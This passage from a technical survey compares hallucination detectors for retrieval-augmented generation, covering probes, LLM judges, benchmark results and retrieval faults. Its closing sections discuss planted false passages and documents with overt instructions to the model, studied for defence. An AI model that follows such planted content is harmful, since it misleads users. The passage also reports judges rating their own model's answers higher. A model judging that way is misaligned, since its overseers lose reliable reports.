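Here *h* is a hidden state, often averaged over the answer, and *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples. The language model does not change, so training a probe takes little computation.

Uncertainty scores do not need labelled examples at all. A common one is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer:

H = −Σ p × ln p, summed over possible tokens

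If the generator gives "1890" and "1964" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 0.98 and the other 0.02, the entropy is 0.10. However, entropy does not show what the generator is uncertain about. It can be high when the generator is choosing between "opened" and "was completed", even if both are acceptable, and low when the generator writes "World Heritage Site" from memory rather than from the source.

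Parchiev and colleagues used their SIRIN toolkit to compare probes, uncertainty scores and text-only detectors on RAGTruth and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset for which Qwen3-4B wrote new answers. The table gives AUROC for whole responses. For probes and encoders, it shows the best result on each test.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth business descriptions | SQuAD 2.0 |
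|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.846 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.784 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.796 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-4B with a prompt | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
| Combined uncertainty scores | – | – | – | 0.690 |

Four of these rows use Qwen3-4B, which makes them easy to compare. On RAGTruth's questions, the model scored 0.761 when asked for a verdict, but a probe that read only its hidden states scored 0.879. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether the text was supported that the model did not use well in its verdict. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B as a judge made even better use of this information, beating the best probe by 5.5 to 9 points on every test.

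The probe's lead over the encoders was largest on summaries, at about 20 points. A different probe, which also used lookback ratios, scored highest on questions but only 0.777 on summaries. Taking the best probe for each test therefore makes probes as a group look slightly better than any single one.

Uncertainty scores did worst among the methods that use internal signals. Average token entropy alone reached 0.674, and combining several scores added only 1.6 points. Parchiev and colleagues recommend probes when labels are scarce and fine-tuned judges when they are plentiful. Their results support the recommendation for judges, but they do not show how few labels a probe needs, because the tests did not vary the size of the training set.

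### When the generator is closed

Companies that sell access to closed models do not normally reveal the models' attention weights or hidden states. Detectors can instead run the finished answer through an open model and use that model's internal signals. *CORTEX* and Bouke's detector are built for this, and Parchiev and colleagues did the same on RAGTruth because nobody had saved the original generators' hidden states.

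A substitute model's signals reflect how that model processes the text, not why the generator wrote it. If a closed model added the World Heritage remark from memory, the substitute's hidden states cannot show where the remark came from. They may reflect only a mismatch between the remark and the passages. Such a detector works more like an entailment model than like a detector that tracks how the generator used its source.

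Using a substitute model in place of the original generator may not matter much for a probe, which needs only a model that reads the text well. It matters more for uncertainty scores, which Parchiev and colleagues left out of their RAGTruth test because a substitute's uncertainty matches the original generator's poorly. It can also matter for ReDeEP. Chen and colleagues ran it on RAGTruth with two Llama-2 models, first on each model's own responses and then on responses from all six generators. AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.727 with the 13B model, but only from 0.747 to 0.737 with the 7B model.

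Tan and colleagues report better results with a substitute model. Their classifier, trained on signals from Qwen3-0.6b, had an F1 of 75% both on that model's own responses and on responses from GPT-4.1 mini, where GPT-5 scored 77%. However, LettuceDetect produced the initial labels, and Tan and colleagues kept only responses where at least one of two language-model judges agreed with it. Because the classifier was trained on these labels, it could learn LettuceDetect's labelling patterns, including its false alarms, while GPT-5 could not. The classifier's precision was only 63%, and the published percentages imply that the GPT-4.1 mini test had just 83 faulty responses.

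### Moving a detector to another model

Even with open models, a detector trained on one generator may not work on another. Attention heads have no standard order, so head 13 in one model need not do the same job as head 13 in another. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) show this in *LEMON* with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. They compared the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions for the same hallucinated token and found a correlation of 0.04. One head had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. A logistic regression with one weight per head, trained on one of these models, would therefore apply most of its weights to the wrong heads in the other.

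Chuang and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a linear map from the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B to the 1,024 heads of the 7B model. Their detector then worked on the larger model without new labels, but it performed worse than a detector trained on the 13B model. When both were trained on questions and tested on summaries with spans marked in advance, their AUROCs were 0.735 and 0.840 respectively. The two models are from the same family, which probably made the transfer easier.

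LEMON treats the tokens as a network linked by attention. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the heads in a layer, so it doesn't need to match heads between models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues train it on several models and then run it on one it has not seen. Across 16 models and six datasets, covering hallucinations and attempts to make models produce harmful content, it beat the best alternative by up to 14 AUROC points. It adds less than 8% overhead to generating a response.

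### Long inputs

Some of these detectors also run out of memory on long documents. An attention head assigns a weight to each pair of tokens, so doubling the input quadruples the number of weights. Models can generate text without keeping all the weights, but ReDeEP has to store them. Storing the weights from Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads at two bytes each takes about 33 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens and 131 gigabytes for 8,000.

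Chen and colleagues ran into this limit on the long contexts in TRIVIA+. On a graphics card with 95 gigabytes of memory, ReDeEP could not process 14% of responses with the 7B model or 22% with the 13B model. They gave those responses a neutral score of 0.5.

| ReDeEP's model | F1 on RAGTruth | F1 on TRIVIA+ | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.630 | 0.535 | 0.737 | 0.593 |
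| Llama-2-13B | 0.612 | 0.531 | 0.727 | 0.600 |

Roughly 35% of responses are faulty in each dataset, so prevalence does not explain the fall. At that rate, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.52, and ReDeEP did barely better than that on TRIVIA+. The 13B version's recall of 96% and precision of 37% imply that it flagged about nine responses in ten.

The neutral scores must account for some of the decline in AUROC, since they carry no information about the response, but they are unlikely to account for all of it with the 7B model. If the other 86% of responses had kept their RAGTruth AUROC of 0.737, and the unprocessed ones had been ranked at random among them, the overall AUROC would still have been around 0.7. TRIVIA+ also differs from RAGTruth in its subjects and generators, so Chen and colleagues' results do not show how much of the remaining decline comes from length.

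## Unsupported claims that are missed and correct claims that are flagged

Two detectors with the same F1 can make different mistakes. One may accept any true statement, even if the source doesn't support it, while the other may flag harmless paraphrases. The most detailed study of such mistakes is FINAL, a benchmark that Peisakhovsky and colleagues released in September 2025. The earlier examples about Apollo 11 and Philips come from it.

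### The FINAL study

FINAL builds on DeFacto, a collection of news summaries in which people had explained each summary's errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues split and corrected the explanations until each described a single error, then recorded errors that the first annotators had missed. Only a quarter of the explanations needed no change. FINAL has 1,405 summaries and 2,131 errors. The researchers did all the annotation themselves.

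The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. Each model was given a source and its summary and asked to list every fact in the summary that the source did not support. An item counted as correct only if it described an error that the annotators had also described. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
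|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Request with worked examples | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Free reasoning before the list | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Fixed atomic-fact pipeline | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| "Is there any error?" first, then free reasoning | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| The same, with a perfect first answer | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with free reasoning had the best single result, an F1 of 0.67. It found two-thirds of the errors, and about a third of the errors it reported were false positives. Precision would be lower in most real systems, because errors are less common there than in FINAL, where 80% of summaries contain at least one.

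The pipeline checks atomic facts one at a time, as FActScore does, and then merges duplicate reports. The researchers conclude that free reasoning works better than the pipeline, but most of the difference comes from Gemini, which scored 0.57 with free reasoning and 0.42 with the pipeline. The other three models averaged 0.61 with free reasoning and 0.59 with the pipeline.

Asking first whether the summary had any error did more harm, because the models wrongly cleared many faulty summaries and the second step never examined those. Asking for a full list of errors and treating any listed error as a "faulty" verdict gave a higher F1 on the yes-or-no question than asking that question directly. The researchers suggest that having to find every error makes a model check more thoroughly.

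### Why true additions get through

For each model, the researchers sorted 150 missed errors into four kinds. They illustrate these with a source about a Japanese spacecraft, Hayabusa2, that landed on an asteroid and returned samples to Earth:

- A true addition names the asteroid as Ryugu, which is correct but not in the source.
- A false addition names it as Bennu, a different asteroid.
- An alteration states that the spacecraft will return the samples, although it already has.
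- A wrong combination calls the research groundbreaking, when the source uses that word for the mission.

True additions were the most common kind of miss for all four models. Of GPT-4o's 150 misses, 102 were true additions and 17 were false additions. This count alone does not show that true additions are harder to detect, since they may also be the most common error in the dataset. Two further tests on GPT-4o give better evidence.

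The first test measured whether GPT-4o's existing knowledge covered the added facts. For example, a source might describe Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon, and the summary might add the date, 20 July 1969. Annotators wrote a question that the added fact would answer, such as when Armstrong first walked on the Moon. GPT-4o then judged whether the proposed answer was correct, ten times with the options in each of two orders. For most of the true additions, it rated the answer as almost certainly correct.

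In the second test, annotators replaced each true addition with a similar false one. For example, if a summary correctly placed protests in London but the source gave no location, they might change London to another British city. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of these false versions, although it had missed all the true additions.

GPT-4o most likely accepted the original claims because they agreed with its own knowledge, which it used in place of evidence from the source. The source mentions neither the original claims nor the false versions, so a detector that only compared the two texts would have treated both alike. A long source or an inconspicuous phrase can't explain the misses, because either would have hidden the false version just as well.

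In the swap test, GPT-4o could have caught the false versions by recognising them as false, without consulting the source. The result therefore shows that the model's knowledge affects its verdict, but not that it checks the source properly when it doesn't already know whether a claim is true. Testing it on invented facts about invented people would show whether it does. The researchers also don't report a second run on the unchanged claims. GPT-4o might have caught some of them on another attempt, though probably far fewer than 88%.

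Some true additions also follow from the source for anyone with a little background knowledge. In one example in the FINAL prompts, the source describes a fatal house fire in Forest Gate, and the summary's statement that it happened in east London is labelled unsupported. Forest Gate is in east London, so a model that accepts the claim may be interpreting the place name rather than ignoring the evidence. Changing "east" to "west" would create a contradiction, which is easier to detect than an addition, and this may account for part of the 88.1%.

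Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a simpler test that avoids some of these problems. A judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and only has to decide whether the candidate matches the reference. The researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones and wrote candidates to match. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with someone who had no link to football.

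GPT-4o judged answers to a set of science questions with 98.5% accuracy when given the original references and 49.8%, no better than guessing, when given unrelated wrong ones. Accuracy fell most on candidate answers that matched the wrong reference, because judges often rejected them. When Lee and colleagues instead took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its own wrong answer as the reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Judges therefore lose accuracy when a reference conflicts with what they believe, not simply because it is false.

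The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of current judges, but their results suggest that newer models have largely overcome it, at least on this easy task. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49 points with unrelated references, while the version trained to reason lost 14.

### Newer models on longer sources

Court decisions are a harder test because the source is long and the model checking the claims may have a lot of legal knowledge. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a dataset of 3,396 short claims built from 85 decisions of the New York Court of Appeals. The claims, mostly written by a language model, are of the kind that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. A quarter are supported by the decision, half contradict it and a quarter are absent from it. Seven models classified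 the claims, with the full decision as input.

On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the absent claims as supported, but only 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest model, raised the first average considerably by accepting nearly half of the absent claims. The other six models averaged 9.9%. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, accepted 3.7% of the absent claims and 3.4% of the contradicted ones. It was also used to build the dataset and may have generated the claims, which could have made them easier for it to classify.

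Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong, and found that models often relied on legal knowledge instead of the text. One claim described a case as an appeal about leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision identifies that offence only by its statute number, section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. As with Forest Gate, a lawyer would probably accept the description, though a strict reader would reject it.

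Models from 2026 still miss some unsupported claims. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one fact in each set of retrieved passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages, and many of their answers contained the known error. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages. They flagged 85% of the answers that repeated the false claim, but only 67% of those that gave both the true and the false version.

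These were contradictions of facts that were usually true, so a judge could have detected them using either the passages or its own knowledge. The experiment does not show how often 2026 models accept added claims that are true but absent from the passages.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested two fast commercial "decision models" on LLM-AggreFact, which contains both additions and contradictions. Decision models, introduced in 2026, return a probability for a closed question instead of writing text. Each model accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones.

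### Five kinds of false alarm

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also sorted 100 false alarms from each model into five kinds, which they illustrate with a correct summary of the Hayabusa2 article. In the summary, "Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft" reached an asteroid, took samples there and "has returned" them to Earth.

| Kind | What the model reports | Why the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked statement | The source does not mention a return to Earth. | The source states that the probe returned the samples. |
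| Missed deduction | The source does not call Hayabusa2 Japanese. | It mentions a Japanese spacecraft and then names the probe, which is clearly the same craft. |
| Omission | The summary leaves out that the mission was a major achievement. | Leaving something out does not make the remaining claims unsupported. |
| Over-literal reading | The summary has "spacecraft" where the source has "probe". | Both words fit the same object. |
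| Invented conflict | "Has returned" implies a recent landing, and the source gives no date. | The summary makes no claim about when the landing took place. |

The models' most common mistakes were missing deductions and flagging omissions as errors. Telling them to ignore missing details did not stop them from flagging omissions, so a simple safeguard would be to make them quote the incorrect words in the summary, since an omission has no words to quote. The researchers included such a rule in the prompt they used to find extra errors for the dataset, but their published detection prompts require only a description.

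Missed deductions are harder to prevent, because accepting a deduction is similar to accepting a true addition. Both go beyond the literal words of the source. But a reader can identify the Japanese spacecraft as Hayabusa2 from the article alone, and needs outside knowledge to name the asteroid. A judge told to reject everything the source does not state would catch "Ryugu" and probably raise more false alarms about "Japan's".

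Some apparent false alarms are real errors that the labels missed. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted false claim. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different error. One answer attributed a change in lease accounting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, when the passages attributed it to a separate standards board. Of the other three cases, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. Because one reviewer checked only 25 cases, the share of genuine false alarms could still be as high as 12%.

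### Weaknesses by kind of claim and by subject

The PARCEL results show which changes current models detect. The table gives accuracy for the six models other than Llama 3.3, and for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

| Change | Example | Six models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition removed | "Admissible if" becomes "admissible regardless of" | 97% | 98% |
| Outcome reversed | "Affirmed" becomes "reversed" | 96% | 97% |
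| Similar name swapped in | Another judge or statute from the same decision | 93% | 98% |
| View given to the wrong side | The majority's holding attributed to a dissent | 86% | 86% |
| Plausible detail added | A filing date or the length of a sentence | 89% | 96% |
| Argument added | The court declined to address a point that nobody had raised | 84% | 93% |
| Precedent added | A relevant case that the decision does not cite | 83% | 95% |

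The last three rows slightly understate how well the models detect unsupported claims. A model got no credit if it labelled a claim as contradicted when the claim was only absent from the source, even though it had correctly rejected the claim.

Plain reversals are now easy to detect. Misattributions are harder to detect, even for the best model. To recognise that a holding belongs to a court's majority, a model has to track whose opinion each passage comes from, perhaps over many pages. A generator makes a similar error when it states a road bridge's opening year as that of a railway bridge.

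These results do not cover every change to a hedge or a negation. Removing a condition from a legal rule is more conspicuous than changing "may" to "will". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a useful way to adapt existing test data for negation by inserting "not", which turns a correct claim into a hallucination and can turn a hallucination into a correct claim. A detector that only checks for matching names and topics would give both versions the same verdict.

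Detectors can flag a correct number when its format differs from the source's. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector with human labels on financial text. The detector missed 1 of 88 plain errors but flagged 7 of 54 correct items. In six of those seven, the model had copied the source's figure correctly but written it as a currency amount, in a format like "$5 million". Converting amounts to a common form before comparing them should prevent most such false alarms.

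A trained detector may do little better than chance on an unfamiliar subject. The DeBERTa detector that Chundru and Biswas trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.515 on SciFact's biomedical claims. DeBERTa reached 0.582 when they trained it on 484 biomedical examples alone, and 0.610 when they trained it on HaluEval first. PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on medical papers, reached 0.808 after training on the same biomedical examples. Pretraining on medical text therefore seems to have helped more than training on HaluEval, although the test set was small.

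In law, the choice of model also makes a large difference. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested agents that look up court opinions to check how a document cites them. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the misquotations and misrepresented opinions, while weaker models found about half. GPT-5 also spent more of its steps searching and reading the opinions it had retrieved.

### Whether judges favour their own model's text

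Many companies use the same model to write answers and check them, so a judge that is too lenient on its own text would miss errors. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), judges rated their own model's responses 3.23% higher on average. The bias is clearer when judges rank answers by general quality. Each of the eight judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own model's medical answers higher than outside judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar preference for models from the same family, even after adjusting for quality.

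Checking an answer against a source depends less on taste than judging its overall quality, and there is weaker evidence that judges favour their own model's answers in this task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found no significant self-preference in simulated RAG tasks. Selvam and Ghosh compared judges on the same answers, so differences in answer quality could not affect the result. On average, a judge detected 0.5 percentage points fewer of the planted errors in its own model's answers than the other two judges did, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points fewer to 1.7 points more.

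That average combines different results for the three models. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 each caught almost four points fewer errors in their own answers than the other judges did, while Gemini 3.5 Flash caught six points more. Much of this pattern arises because Gemini was the strictest judge of every model's answers. Such differences in strictness cancel out in the average, which makes it more reliable than the individual models' results.

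Shared training knowledge may be a bigger risk than favouritism. If a generator adds a true fact from its training, a judge built on the same model has probably learned that fact too and will probably accept it, as GPT-4o did in FINAL. The planted errors in *Eval-Pair Matrix* were contradictions, so that experiment could not reveal this effect. Using a judge from another company would not remove the risk, because most large models have learned facts such as Hayabusa2's visit to Ryugu.

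Hiding the author's name from the judge is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story requirements instead of written text. They showed no self-preference when they did not know who had chosen a set, but gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, even when the label was false. But among the medical judges, revealing the authors slightly reduced self-preference.

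### How much the remedies help

Lee and colleagues provide the best measurements of the effect of instructions, having tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost with each prompt when a wrong reference replaced the correct one, averaged over four datasets. The last row gives GPT-5's loss for comparison.

| Prompt | Unrelated wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
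|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Stronger instructions | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning, with several answers combined | 41.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5, standard | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Stronger instructions cut the loss by a third when the reference was absurd but did little when it was plausible, the more realistic case. Prompting GPT-4o to reason nearly halved the loss for plausible references but slightly increased it for absurd ones, apparently because the extra steps drew on what the model had learned in training. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 helped far more than any of these prompts.

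Training judges on counterfactual examples, where the right verdict conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, is promising but has little direct evidence behind it. Lee and colleagues propose it but did not test it. The nearest evidence comes from MiniCheck, which lost almost 15 points of balanced accuracy without its synthetic training examples, some of which were pairs of documents that differed by one sentence. That figure covers every kind of error, so it does not show how much the pairs helped with true additions.

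Requiring a quotation for every accepted claim should also help, because a judge cannot quote a sentence that names Ryugu if the source has none. It might still quote the sentence about landing on an asteroid and treat that as enough. Selvam and Ghosh asked judges to identify the passage behind each reported error, and the judges chose one containing the original version of an altered fact 94% to 98.5% of the time. Judges can therefore usually locate a contradiction, but the experiment did not compare them with judges that were not asked to identify a passage.

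Jia and colleagues' detector compares each name or number in an answer with the best-matching passage, then repeats the comparison without that passage. If support drops sharply, it treats the match as unreliable. In the Forth bridges example, "1964" appears only in the passage about the road bridge, so the detector would rightly flag it. But "1890" also appears in only one passage, so the detector would flag that too. The test works best when several passages repeat the same fact.

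Combining detectors mostly changes the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose two judges each catch 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 10% of supported ones, and their mistakes are independent. Flagging a claim when either judge flags it catches 91% of unsupported claims but wrongly flags 19% of supported ones. Requiring both judges to flag it reduces false alarms to 1% but catches only 49% of unsupported claims. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses the either-judge rule with two GPT-4.1 judgements. Two judgements from the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the effect of combining them is probably smaller than in this example.

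Hobbs and Hinson, who work for the company that makes GauntletScore, use a rule closer to the second. Their system combines the two decision models with a larger general model, and counts a contradiction only when two of the three agree. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 79.5%, 1.7 and 2.2 points higher than the decision models alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored only 0.4 points higher than the general model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It accepted 2.7 points more of the supported claims than the general model did, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

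Majority voting has a similar limit. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a vote among three judges often helped, but o3-mini-high alone did better on RAGTruth's questions. Demir and Canbaz suggest voting because all seven models failed on few of the claims in PARCEL. However, at least four models failed on 4.7% of the claims, so a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

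## Retrieval errors that a support check does not reveal

A judge can correctly compare a claim with the evidence and still give a misleading verdict if that evidence is incomplete or false. These faults arise before the evidence reaches the judge, so a better judge does not always fix them.

### Evidence spread over several passages

Some correct claims rest on two passages, neither of which is enough alone. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, give the example of a question asking what position the manager of the football club Tianjin Quanjian once held. The answer is "captain", but no single passage identifies Fabio Cannavaro as both the manager and a former captain. The highest entailment score from any one passage was 0.115, below the threshold of 0.4. Joining the two relevant passages raised the score to 0.842.

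Their method, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, groups related text before checking it:

1. Software cuts the retrieved documents into segments, and a small encoder turns each segment into a vector.
2. It links two segments if the distance between their vectors is no more than the average for all pairs.
3. For each link, it counts how many of the shortest paths between segments pass along it. A high count suggests that the link connects two different clusters of text.
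4. Starting with the highest count, it merges the segments at either end of each link, unless the group would exceed 1,024 tokens.
5. An entailment model scores the answer against each group, and a second model rates how relevant each group is.

The final score is the average of the entailment scores, weighted by relevance.

To test the method, Yang and Huang built a dataset of 72,391 examples from questions that need exactly two documents, with wrong answers written by a language model. Grouping raised the accuracy of the small open HHEM model from 52.9%, close to guessing, to 82.4%, and that of MiniCheck from 80.6% to 85.6%. It did not improve TrueTeacher, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, whose accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.2% on the hardest questions. Larger models can apparently combine the passages without grouping.

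The results on RAGTruth are harder to interpret. With HHEM, the method had an F1 of 85.8% on questions and 73.7% on summaries, but only 41.0% on business descriptions, where flagging every response would score about 78%. Most of RAGTruth's faulty responses are business descriptions, so these figures should combine to an overall F1 of about 55%, but the paper reports 72.2%.

Joining passages can also raise the support score of a claim that they do not support. In another of Yang and Huang's examples, "CityA is a capital city" and "CityA is a city of CountryA" separately score 0.03 and 0.12 as evidence that CityA is the capital of CountryA. Together they score 0.63, but the conclusion does not follow. Sacramento, for example, is a capital city and a city of the United States, but it is the capital of California.

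The simplest alternative is to check the claim against the whole context, as Yu and colleagues do for the free-trial extension. That works only if the detector has the whole context.

### When the detector sees less than the generator

Suppose a generator receives a 60-page bridge inspection report and correctly states that engineers replaced a bearing, a detail from page 52. A detector that processes only the first 40 pages finds no mention of a bearing and flags the claim as invented. Truncation can also hide an error. If page 52 withdraws a finding from page 10, a response that repeats the finding will pass the check.

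A detector that truncates its input can lose most of a long context even when the average loss is small. Bouke limited the context to 1,800 tokens, which kept 94.9% of the text in RAGBench on average but cut the longest contexts to as little as 11.7% of their length. Bouke did not measure how many verdicts the truncation changed.

The effect of shortening retrieved text depends on where the evidence lies. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut the retrieved text for three sets of questions to different lengths. Cutting it from 10,000 tokens to 6,000 hardly changed the share of questions answerable from the text, and cutting it further to 2,000 lowered that share modestly. The loss could be much greater for a single long report, where the decisive sentence can be on any page.

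A detector that selects its own evidence may also read different text from what the generator read. Jia and colleagues' detector looks for the best match for a name or number in the claim. If that match shares only keywords with the claim, the detector can miss the real support or find support that does not exist. Fetching the sources again can also change the evidence. The AI Overviews study marked correct temperatures as errors because the forecast pages had changed.

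The best safeguard is to save the exact text that the generator received and give it to the detector. If that text is too long to check in full, the detector should report that it checked only part, because a claim not found in the first 40 pages may still be supported later in the source.

### Passages that disagree

When retrieved passages contradict each other, a response can follow one and conflict with another. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right response depends on why the passages disagree. Its dataset, CONFLICTS, has 458 search queries, each with about nine Google results. Expert annotators sorted the queries into five types.

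| Type | Queries | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer plainly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the compatible answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest information |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

Cattan and colleagues tested six models with an ordinary prompt. Depending on the model, sources supported 90% to 98% of the factual sentences, but only 59% to 68% of responses handled the conflict between sources as expected. One response said that the fifth season of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017 and "was released" on 30 May 2017. A support check would pass both sentences because each date had a source, but the second source had given the date of the final episode as the release date.

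Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated part of this experiment on 406 of the queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the conflict as expected 88% of the time, compared with 66% in the original study. Both studies used the same prompt to generate answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but Khatri and colleagues note that their judge gave higher ratings. The share of conflicts that this model mishandles could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 34%.

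Telling the generator the correct type of conflict helped in both studies, but models often misjudge the type. The most accurate model that Khatri and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right for 70% of queries. Removing every publication date made no significant difference, although they had expected dates to help models recognise outdated pages. The models seem to rely on cues in the text, such as the word "former" or conflicting values. An old page written as if it were current may therefore be hard to recognise as outdated, even with its date attached.

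Researchers also disagree about what a response to conflicting passages must do to pass. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) passes a response only if it explicitly points out the contradiction, and fails one that says only that there is not enough information. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses the CONFLICTS queries but requires "I don't know" when there is no single agreed answer.

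The next table applies five rules to two responses. In the first case, an old page gives the closing time of the Forth Bridge visitor centre as four o'clock and a new page gives it as five, and the response gives only the new time. In the second case, studies conflict on whether fasting helps people with diabetes, and the response describes both sides.

| Rule | "It closes at five" | Both sides on fasting |
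|---|---|---|
| One supporting passage is enough | Pass | Pass |
| Any contradiction is a failure | Fail | Pass |
| The response must point out the conflict (*EnterpriseRAG*) | Fail | Pass |
| The response must suit the type of conflict (Cattan and colleagues) | Pass | Pass |
| Use the newest information, but abstain if there is no agreed answer (*Cognitive Pairwise Training*) | Pass | Fail |

For a visitor, the fourth rule gives the most useful results, but it requires the checker to identify the type of conflict correctly. A detector that cannot do this reliably should report "the passages disagree" as a separate result instead of a pass or a fail.

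### False and planted sources

If the only relevant passage is false, a response that repeats it is still faithful and passes a support check. Instructing the generator to decline when the context is inadequate offers limited protection.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, put the same questions to three small models with different passages. In one condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In another, one passage had been altered to support a wrong answer, and the other four were irrelevant. The prompt told the models to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but an average of 41.6% when a passage was misleading. Asking them to reason first lowered this average only to 37.8%.

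Across all the prompts and methods Setiawan tried, about 60% of the answers based on misleading passages repeated the false name or figure, and 4% were correct. Setiawan counts every answer in this condition as a failure, including the correct ones. A support check would instead pass the answers that repeated the misleading passage and flag those that contradicted it.

Comparing each answer with the model's answer from memory reduced the rate to 13.3%, but it also reduced the share of questions the models answered when the passages were sound from 79% to 33%. Using an entailment model to compare the passages with the answer from memory reduced the rate to 14.0%, and the models still answered 55% of questions when the passages were sound. Neither method works when the model's memory contains the same mistake as the passage.

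These models had at most eight billion parameters. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a larger model but also an old one, on 74 questions that it had answered correctly from memory. When given three false passages per question, GPT-4o got 57% wrong. It also got 38% wrong when given three passages from Wikipedia, perhaps because some of them did not contain the answer. The false passages therefore added about 19 percentage points to the error rate. A single false passage among the three added only four points, or three questions.

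Some detectors try to judge the passages as well as the response. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combine three scores between 0 and 1:

trust = 0.40 × F + 0.35 × C + 0.25 × (1 − P)

F measures how strongly the passages entail the answer, C how well the passages agree with each other, and P how likely they are to have been tampered with. A faithful answer from a poisoned document can have a high F, which hides the warning from P. For example, if F is 0.8, C is 0.7 and P is 0.9, trust is 0.59, above the threshold of 0.5. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply the result by a penalty when P exceeds 0.7:

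penalty = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.7) / 0.3

Here the penalty is 0.73, which lowers trust to 0.43, and the detector flags the answer.

The entailment score alone detected none of the altered sources in the test. The full detector found 40% with no false alarms, but there were only about 15 altered sources, so the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 64%. It found every document with an overt instruction to the model, but none in which only a name or number had changed. It may have missed some altered documents because they were never retrieved, but a changed number also leaves no suspicious wording to detect.

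Other passages can expose a changed fact if they give the correct version. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and altered one source to state a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered sets as misinformation, compared with 3% of the originals. It found no conflict in 28% of the altered sets. Comparing passages would not have helped with Setiawan's questions, because no other passage contained the answer. Detecting the error in that case requires a source outside the retrieved text.

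### Passages that do not answer the question

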